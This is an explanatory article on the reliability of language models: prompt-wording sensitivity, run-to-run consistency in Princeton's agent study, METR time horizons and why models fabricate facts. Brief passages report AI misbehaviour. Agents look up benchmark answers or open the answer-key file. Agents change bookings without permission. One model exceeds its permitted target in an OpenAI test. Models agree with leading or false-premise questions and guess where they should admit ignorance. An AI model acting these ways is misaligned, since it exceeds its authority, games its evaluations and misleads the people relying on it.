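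Call the list that one wording produces $h_0$ and the list from the other wording $h_1$. The difference between them is $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. Let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token $y$. Liu and Chu approximate the change in its logarithm with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance:

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} \, \Delta h$$

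The term with the triangle is the gradient. It records how much the log probability changes when each number in the list moves slightly. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then limits the size of the right-hand side to the length of the gradient multiplied by the length of $\Delta h$:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

The closer together the two wordings end up inside the model, the tighter the limit, so close wordings must get nearly the same answer, while distant ones may get very different answers. In a made-up example, the gradient has length 0.01 and the correct token has a probability of 40% with the first wording. If the two wordings are 7 units apart, the token's probability with the second wording must be between 37% and 43%. If they are 70 units apart, it can be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

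Liu and Chu then measured the distance layer by layer. For comparison, they trained an image classifier to sort photographs into ten classes, and it pulled pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Language models instead pushed prompts with the same meaning further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, two versions of a question started almost at the same point and were about 70 units apart by the end. The gradient shrank in the later layers, but not by enough to compensate, so the limit on the difference grew looser as the prompts went through the network. They interpret this to mean that the model has no step that identifies the two wordings as the same request, so it has to learn each during training, with no guarantee that it learns them equally well.

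To test this, they forced $\Delta h$ to zero at a chosen layer, and the model became less sensitive to wording. This is limited evidence, since almost any network would respond more alike to two inputs if its internal states were made the same. Stronger evidence is that, within each family of models, those with looser limits also scored worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. However, the straight-line approximation holds for short distances, and 70 units may not be short. The eleven models were also small and mostly old, from GPT-2 and Pythia to Qwen1.5 4B, so the mechanism is plausible for current systems but hasn't yet been shown in one.

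The method helps explain why a misspelling can matter more than a synonym. In a test on Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors changed the model's internal state more than stray punctuation or spacing did, and paraphrases changed it least. A misspelled word breaks into different tokens from the correct one, while a paraphrase that replaces one word leaves most of the tokens unchanged.

Sadrieh found signs of the same difficulty in training. Each training example nudges a model's parameters, the numbers it learns, up or down a little. When Sadrieh trained Llama 3.2 1B on several phrasings of the same example at once, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging the nudges cancelled about a fifth of their strength. A training method that kept only the nudges agreeing with the majority roughly halved the variation between phrasings in the study's two smallest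 models. It lost its advantage in the two larger ones, which Sadrieh trained with a technique that takes less computing power and adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Developers can therefore reduce sensitivity to wording, at least in small models, and users needn't assume that the next version of a system will be as sensitive.

### Changed answers behind a steady average

Suppose two wordings of an instruction each get 80 of 100 requests right, but they get only 70 of the same requests right.

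| | Second wording right | Second wording wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First wording right** | 70 | 10 |
| **First wording wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Both wordings score 80%, but each fails on ten requests that the other handles, so 20 answers are right or wrong depending on which wording the user typed. Learning to write better prompts wouldn't help, because neither wording is better overall.

Some of those 20 changes may be due to chance rather than wording, since repeated runs of identical prompts also produce different answers. If running the first wording twice changed 12 answers, most of the apparent effect of rewording would be due to chance. Both Kostić and colleagues and Sadrieh largely removed chance variation by always taking the most probable token. Users of ordinary chatbots generally can't do this, so their answers vary for both reasons, and they can't separate the two from a single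 answer.

Sadrieh's thesis puts a number on the pattern in the table. For each test example, it takes the gap between the best and the worst phrasing and averages these gaps over all examples. It then takes the gap between the phrasing with the best overall average and the one with the worst. The second gap is never larger than the first, and the share that it leaves unexplained is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between overall averages}}{\text{average gap per example}}$$

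In the table, the averages are equal and the gap per request is 0.2, because 20 of the 100 requests have a gap of 1 and the rest have none. So $\rho$ is 1, meaning the effect of wording depends entirely on which wording is used for which request. If the second wording had instead got only 60 right, all among the 80 that the first got right, the gap between the averages and the gap per request would both be 0.2. Then $\rho$ would be 0, and the user should switch to the first wording.

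Across eleven sets of test questions, $\rho$ averaged 54%. More than half of the variability per example came from how particular phrasings interacted with particular examples, so a user couldn't have removed it by finding the best phrasing overall. The figure exceeded 70% on tests of logical inference and word meaning, but was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few phrasings did badly on everything. The four models were small open ones (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B) that Sadrieh had trained further. In the Qwen pair, the figure fell from 66% in the smaller model to 41% in the larger, so it may well be lower still in the systems most people use.

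People form firm and conflicting views about prompts partly because someone who rewords a failed request and then gets a good answer will naturally credit the new wording. In many cases, the new wording would have failed on the next request and the old wording would have worked.

### Crude scoring, and people who waver too

Much of the early evidence that wording changes the answer came from how researchers scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers often marked right answers wrong because they weren't in the expected form. A program that looks for "B" may reject an answer that gives the text of option B instead. Another common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, without reading a written answer. A change of layout can disturb those probabilities even if the model would have answered correctly in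 its own words.

The study tested twelve prompt templates on seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With probability scoring, Gemma's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another AI model judged whether the answers meant the same as the answer key, Gemma averaged about 90%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the standard scoring program already recognised equivalent formulas, and the scoring method made little difference.

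This is strong evidence against the most alarming figures, but another result in the same paper matters more to a user and suggests that wording can still change whether an answer is right. The researchers had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues count that as high agreement, and it is high enough for comparing models. For the other 27%, at least one of the twelve equivalent prompts changed whether the answer was correct.

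| Test | Questions with the same result under all twelve templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 86% |
| OpenbookQA, elementary science | 80% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 68% |
| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 52% |

Agreement across all twelve wordings is a demanding standard, because one odd result fails it, and two wordings picked at random would agree more often. The human marking also avoided the crude scoring that inflated earlier results. So the averages were steady, but a substantial minority of answers did change, most often on the hardest questions. Crude scoring is a slightly bigger concern for Sadrieh's 54%, because the thesis scored answers mainly by how many words they shared with the reference answer. However, Sadrieh also read samples of the output, and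 the models were giving different answers, not the same answer in different forms.

People are sensitive to wording too, as survey designers have known for decades. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked people and five models to label texts, giving both groups the same set of differently worded instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B each labelled every text 100 times per version. The researchers also recruited ten Americans for each pairing of text and instruction, and asked them how offensive a comment was or which emotion a passage expressed.

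Both the models and the people changed their answers when the researchers replaced the set of labels, for example with synonyms or a finer scale. This is reasonable, because a person who would call a remark "somewhat offensive" has to choose something else if that label is removed. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels give no one a reason to change an answer, but they affected the models more than the people.

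Some sensitivity to wording may reflect real ambiguity in the material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models generally gave less consistent answers across prompts on texts that three human coders also disagreed about. The pattern was statistically significant for six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, although its strength and even its direction varied between models. If a user gets two different answers to "Is this email rude?", the email may be ambiguous, but ambiguity can't explain different answers about the notice period in a contract that gives it as 60 days.

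### Wording that changes the request

The rewordings so far were meant to keep the meaning the same. In practice, people also phrase requests in ways that add something or leave something out, and the reasons the answers then change are easier for users to predict.

A hint about the answer the user would like can change the answer the system gives. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) put yes-or-no questions to a range of open and commercial models and added phrases that seek agreement. Many of the models became more likely to answer "Yes". Someone who asks "This clause lets us cancel early, doesn't it?" is therefore more likely to be told that it does than someone who asks "Does this clause let us cancel early?" Most people wouldn't think of such a small change in wording as an instruction to the system.

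The models were particularly vulnerable when the researchers replaced a word with its opposite. If a system answers "Yes" to both "Is this clause enforceable?" and "Is this clause unenforceable?", at least one answer is wrong, but a user who asked only one of the questions wouldn't see the contradiction. Takayama and colleagues found some of these tendencies in models that had only learned to predict text, before developers trained them to be helpful assistants. So a tendency to please users can't be the whole cause, and the later training didn't fully remove the problem.

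A false premise biases the answer in the same way, but more strongly. "Why does the contract let us leave with 30 days' notice?" assumes that the notice period is 30 days. If the contract requires 60, a useful answer has to correct that assumption. "What notice does the contract require?" leaves the system free to find the right number. The neutral question is just as easy to write, but users have to notice that they were assuming something.

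Li, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a consideration is added in the same scenarios where rewording had no reliable effect. They inserted one sentence into a model's written reasoning before it chose. A sentence saying that protecting a living animal should take priority over property raised the share of choices favouring the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points in four open models. An equally long reminder of the physical facts moved choices towards the object by at most 5 points. The effects may differ in size when the sentence is in the user's prompt instead. Still, the results suggest that users who want an unprejudiced answer should pay more attention to any principle or preference they mention in passing than to their choice of synonyms.

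Leaving out details has a different effect, because the system has to guess them. Xie and colleagues give the example of a request for "a python function to sort a list", which could produce a slow textbook method, a faster one, or a single line that calls Python's built-in sorting command. All of them sort the list, but the difference in speed would matter to a programmer with a million records. "Check the inputs" is even vaguer, since it could mean checking that each input is a number or that the numbers make sense. The request is as much at fault for this variation as the model is, and a human assistant who couldn't ask questions would have the same trouble.

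Chat systems allow questions and corrections, so a user can begin with a vague request and add requirements along the way, but this can make the answers worse. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving mathematics problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performance was 39% lower on average than when the same models received the whole instruction at once.

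The models did worse because they answered too early. A model would guess at the missing requirements, produce a full solution, and keep building on it after later messages contradicted the guess. Splitting up the instruction wasn't the cause, since the models did nearly as well as usual when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. When the pieces came in separate messages, a model's best attempts were only a little worse than usual, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. All of these models have since been replaced, so the 39% is probably out of date, but the remedy is easy enough to be worth using anyway. A user whose requirements have accumulated over ten messages can put them into a single prompt and start a new conversation.

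### What tests say about prompting advice

Much of the advice on writing prompts is based on someone's good results with a few requests. The 80-of-100 example shows why that is weak evidence. A fair test requires running many questions many times, with and without the recommended phrase, and checking the results for individual questions as well as the average.

A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has tested the effects of wording in a series called the Prompting Science Reports. In the first, *Prompt Engineering Is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in polite and commanding forms. Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the researchers couldn't predict which. In later reports, they found much the same for offers of a tip and for threats, which made no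 significant difference on average. Asking a model to think step by step brought a small average gain in models that don't reason before answering by default, but it also made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from it and took longer.

Advice to be specific has better support. Xie and colleagues found that stable, high-scoring requests tended to contain technical terms and explicit instructions, so they built an agent that rewrites a user's prompt to include both. For example, it would turn "fix the code" into a request to debug the implementation against syntax standards, and might add an instruction to answer step by step. They tested the agent on six kinds of task, with 2,000 samples of each. An AI grader assigned the scores in the table on a scale of 1 to 100, and the spread is the standard deviation.

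| Task | Average score, before and after | Spread, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Writing code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Converting formats | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Health questions | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

The spread narrowed on every task, while the average rose on four and fell on two. It isn't surprising that stories got worse when the prompt prescribed their form. The small fall on health questions is more concerning. The authors argue that greater predictability justifies it, but that is true only if the predictable answer is a good one. Consistency is not a good reason to choose a system that gives every patient the same slightly worse advice.

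Some of the consistency also came from the rewriting agent making decisions for the user. It turned a request to sort a list into a prompt that required the QuickSort algorithm, although the user hadn't asked for a particular algorithm and most Python programmers would use the built-in command. Once the prompt names the algorithm, the answers agree. Users who write the specific prompt themselves make that choice knowingly and base the details on what they need. For the supply contract, they might ask for every date by which the buyer must act, including dates that depend on a notice period, with the clause number for each. That removes several guesses about what counts as a deadline, which replacing "list" with a synonym would not do.

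## Whether more capable models are also more dependable

A precise request leaves a model less to guess, but the model may still carry it out correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Many users expect the next model to fix this inconsistency. Much of the optimists' argument depends on that expectation, because today's failures matter less if dependability rises with capability. Two groups have produced most of the evidence. Researchers at Princeton ran the same tasks repeatedly on older and newer models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks those systems can complete.

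### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants. Each question has one correct answer, and finding it requires browsing the web, opening files and combining several facts. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund, and the agent has to follow the airline's policies.

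Every agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. More sophisticated ways of estimating confidence each have a drawback for ordinary users. Having a second model judge the work adds cost and delay, training a program to predict failures requires labelled examples, and commercial providers generally don't reveal their models' internal probabilities.

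The study's consistency score, $C$, is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Squaring makes the measure strict, so a task that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all end the same way, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The average is easier to interpret as a rate of disagreement. For five runs per task, the chance that two runs of the same task end differently is $0.625 \times (1 - C)$, which is 10% for a score of 0.84 and 25% for a score of 0.60.

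### What improved and what didn't

The results for GPT-5.2 and the later GPT-5.5 show the general pattern. The customer-service figures below come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages, and the GAIA figures from Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Customer service: GPT-5.2 | Customer service: GPT-5.5 | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 |
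|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but consistency barely changed. If GPT-5.5 were asked the same GAIA question twice, it would get one answer right and the other wrong about a quarter of the time. Rewording prompts hurt the newer model's performance much less than the older one's.

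Calibration improved more clearly than anything else across the 15 models. On customer service tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, the gap was 62 points for the least accurate agent, which got 13% of the questions right, and 3 points for the best-calibrated one. Anthropic's models were generally the best calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose stated confidence on GAIA was consistently too low.

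Discrimination improved on customer service, but on GAIA it stayed flat or got worse. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.57 for discrimination, compared with 0.50 for random confidence ratings. Its user could estimate fairly well how many answers were wrong but would have almost no idea which ones. Even on customer service, setting aside the lowest-confidence answers hardly raised most models' accuracy on the rest. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave ratings that were modestly useful for this. A user who wants to check only the doubtful answers therefore can't rely much on an agent's confidence ratings.

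Newer models generally broke fewer rules, although GPT-5.5 followed all the rules on 93.6% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 94.9% for the older GPT-5.2. GPT-4o checked the transcripts for violations, such as skipping an identity check or changing a booking without permission, and most often found wrong charges and refunds.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to approach a task, so its runs vary more. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the cost varied a lot between runs. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, although their lead was bigger in accuracy than in reliability.

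### How strong the evidence is

The customer-service results rest on only 26 tasks. The benchmark's airline section originally had 50, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys, and Rabanser and colleagues dropped those. The errors had a large effect on scores. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 scored 51.6% on the original tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, and 67.7% on the clean ones, according to the matching page for those tasks. With so few tasks left, small differences between models mean little. If a single task went from five matching results to a three-to-two split, the consistency score would fall by 0.037, which is more than the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

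The apparent gain in the table may also reflect how long the models reasoned rather than any difference between the two generations. At the highest reasoning-effort setting, GPT-5.2's discrimination on the clean tasks was 0.75, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.72.

The researchers also had to correct the consistency formula after releasing a preprint. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the full results, the original version gave a task 0 if even one of its five runs differed from the others. The old score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which was 14 out of 26 for GPT-5.2 at its highest setting. That share is useful, but it treats a task with one odd run in five the same as a task whose runs split almost evenly. The corrected formula gives partial credit, and the researchers say the overall trend remained the same.

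The researchers also fixed problems with GAIA. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on websites that host them. The agents could also open a file that contained the correct answers, and missing software made them fail every task with an Excel file. The study used only one agent design for each benchmark, so these faults affected every model, and a different design might give different results. Running the agents at temperature 0 probably also made them look more consistent than they would be at the settings people normally use.

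A less obvious problem is that the consistency score depends on accuracy. Agents that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed get high scores, while those in between have more tasks that could go either way. The GAIA results follow this pattern:

| Accuracy on GAIA | Number of agents | Consistency of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 13% to 32% | 5 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 33% to 63% | 6 | 0.58 to 0.76 |
| 68% to 79% | 4 | 0.83 to 0.84 |

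So a flat trend over two years could partly reflect models moving from failing predictably through accuracies near 50%, where results are least predictable. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GAIA is reasonably fair, because their accuracies are similarly far from 50%, at 17 and 13 points. But the four most accurate agents were all among the most consistent, as one would expect if agents become consistent once they are accurate enough.

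The study's overall reliability score also has limited room to rise, because it averages consistency, the quality of the confidence ratings, and robustness, and most models already score close to 1 on robustness. The researchers say that GPT-5.5 was no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor, but their table gives GPT-5.5 an overall score of 0.79 and GPT-5.2 a score of 0.72. Most of that difference comes from robustness, because GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its accuracy when tools failed and GPT-5.5 lost none. The researchers may have been comparing GPT-5.5 with a GPT-5.2 entry that used more reasoning.

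Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable automatically. They are right that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent and that complete confidence in its answers would be justified, but that current models are far from this on realistic tasks. They expect the gap to persist because the field keeps writing harder benchmarks. That reason is less convincing for users, because everyday jobs such as refund requests don't get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark. On a fixed set of these jobs, rising accuracy must eventually leave little room for inconsistency. The study shows that this hadn't happened by mid-2026, and that until it does, users learn little from accuracy alone about which answers to trust.

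### The models of late 2026

The Princeton results don't cover the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 series. Li, Ko and colleagues ran simulated office jobs twenty times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked higher for completing a job every time than for single runs, so some newer models may be more consistent than their accuracy would predict. But Claude Opus 5.5 gave mixed results on many of the financial audit tasks.

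A newer model can also perform worse for a particular use. In July, Toloka, a company that sells data and testing for AI, compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same tasks with the same visible settings. GPT-5.6 did worse on both single and repeated runs. Toloka tested the two models at different times, so it couldn't rule out hidden changes in how OpenAI was running them, and some of the differences were small enough to be chance. A company that upgrades the model behind a working process still has good reason to test the process again.

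OpenAI has reported a large improvement in one kind of dependability. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when the company switched off its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This suggests that developers can reduce a specific failure quickly once they work on it. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about failures it hasn't anticipated.

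More capable models can still misunderstand what someone wants. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. In November, Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capability index.

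### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of AI progress, and people often misread them. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

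Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and now doubles about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon means that the best public models fail about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. It doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for that long, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

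A model that succeeds half the time overall can also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

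Most people want better than even odds before they hand over work. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5 it was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The two figures are enough to sketch the whole curve. If $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length, the chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

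GPT-5's two horizons give a $\beta$ of about 0.8. The last column of this table assumes that a model with a 27-hour horizon has a curve of the same shape.

| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | About 5 hours |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | About 6 minutes |

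METR measured the first two figures for GPT-5 and the 27-hour figure. The others are calculations, and the 99% row is the least certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. GPT-5 might therefore do little better on a 5-minute task than on a 25-minute one, in which case its 90% horizon would be shorter than the calculated nine minutes.

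The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) said in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. November's update added longer tasks. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried different assumptions about the human times and found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the pace of improvement is better established than the length of task a given model can handle.

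Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

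### Errors over a hundred steps

Long tasks are harder partly because they give an agent more chances to go wrong. If its errors are independent and it never fixes them, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

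Agents correct some of their own errors, which makes them much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and corrects four out of five. Its effective error rate is then 0.2% per step, and it completes a 100-step task 82% of the time. Teaching an agent to check its work can therefore help as much as making it more accurate.

In the Princeton tests, most agents kept nearly all their accuracy even when tools had a 20% chance of failing, usually because they tried again or found another way to get the information. But a failed tool generally returns an error message. An agent that copies the wrong date from a contract gets no such message, and every later step may look fine while relying on that date. It is much less clear how often agents catch such mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long runs as a question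 for future research.

METR's figures suggest that simple compounding is only part of the explanation. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate for every minute of human work, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes. GPT-5 therefore failed more short tasks than compounding predicts, and the fitted curve also implies that it succeeds more often on very long ones. Presumably some short tasks contain a step that a model can't do at all, and some long tasks consist of many steps that it does well or can easily correct. Users can't assume that a model will do a task correctly just because the task is short.

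The same curve gives a rough estimate of how quickly more capable models might become more dependable. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length by about 1.8. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the success rate on such a task would rise from 90% to 99% in about 15 months, and to 99.9% in about another 15. This estimate applies only to work like METR's tasks, and only while the doubling time and the shape of the curve stay the same.

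How often users see failures will also depend on whether they keep giving AI the same tasks. On this curve, GPT-5 fails one in five 25-minute tasks, while a model with a 27-hour horizon fails about one in thirty. But someone who moves on to five-hour tasks because the new model can often do them will still see one failure in five, and will have much more work to check each time.

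## How often current systems invent facts, and why

A fabrication, which many people call a hallucination, is a false statement, quotation or source presented as fact. It is harder to notice than an unfinished task or a program that crashes because it reads just like the correct text around it. How much users need to check depends on how often fabrications happen and whether anyone can predict where they will appear.

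### Facts without a pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a group at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation. The group asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

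Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns and the training text contains many examples of them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. That particular date has to appear in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, and large models seldom get it wrong. A less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all.

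Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors. It applies to a base model, which is a model that has only learned to predict text and has had no further training as an assistant. If the training text contains no mistakes, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the share of them that state a fact found only once in the training text. $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. If $s$ is 20%, $N$ is one billion and $\delta$ is zero, the model gets at least 18.9% of these facts wrong.

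The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net are each the only one of their species there, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about a fifth of the birthdays that people write about are probably missing from it. A base model still supplies dates for the missing birthdays, because the documents it imitates usually include a date.

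*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala treats only what appears in the source documents as true. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from errors, but the limit it derives still applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything.

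Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one D. Reasoning helps here because the answer is in the question, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text.

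Users can partly predict where fabrications will occur. Requests for an exact date, a minor official's name or the title of an obscure article are riskier than requests for a fact that appears in thousands of documents.

### When guessing pays

When developers train a base model further to make it a useful assistant, they could also teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

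They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. When $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 75% confidence, the expected gain of 0.75 equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3.

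| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the usual scoring | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The same answer can therefore be worth giving to someone brainstorming but not to someone filling in a legal form. Users can state a confidence threshold in their prompts, but how well this works depends on how well the model can judge its chance of being right. In the Princeton tests, that ability was uneven, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew.

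The argument about tests is less secure than the mathematics because it rests on reasoning about incentives. The researchers didn't train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see whether one invented less. They did recommend that the main rankings penalise wrong answers, and at least one now does. The testing company Artificial Analysis includes a test with such a penalty among the nine in its overall index, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

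### Recall without search

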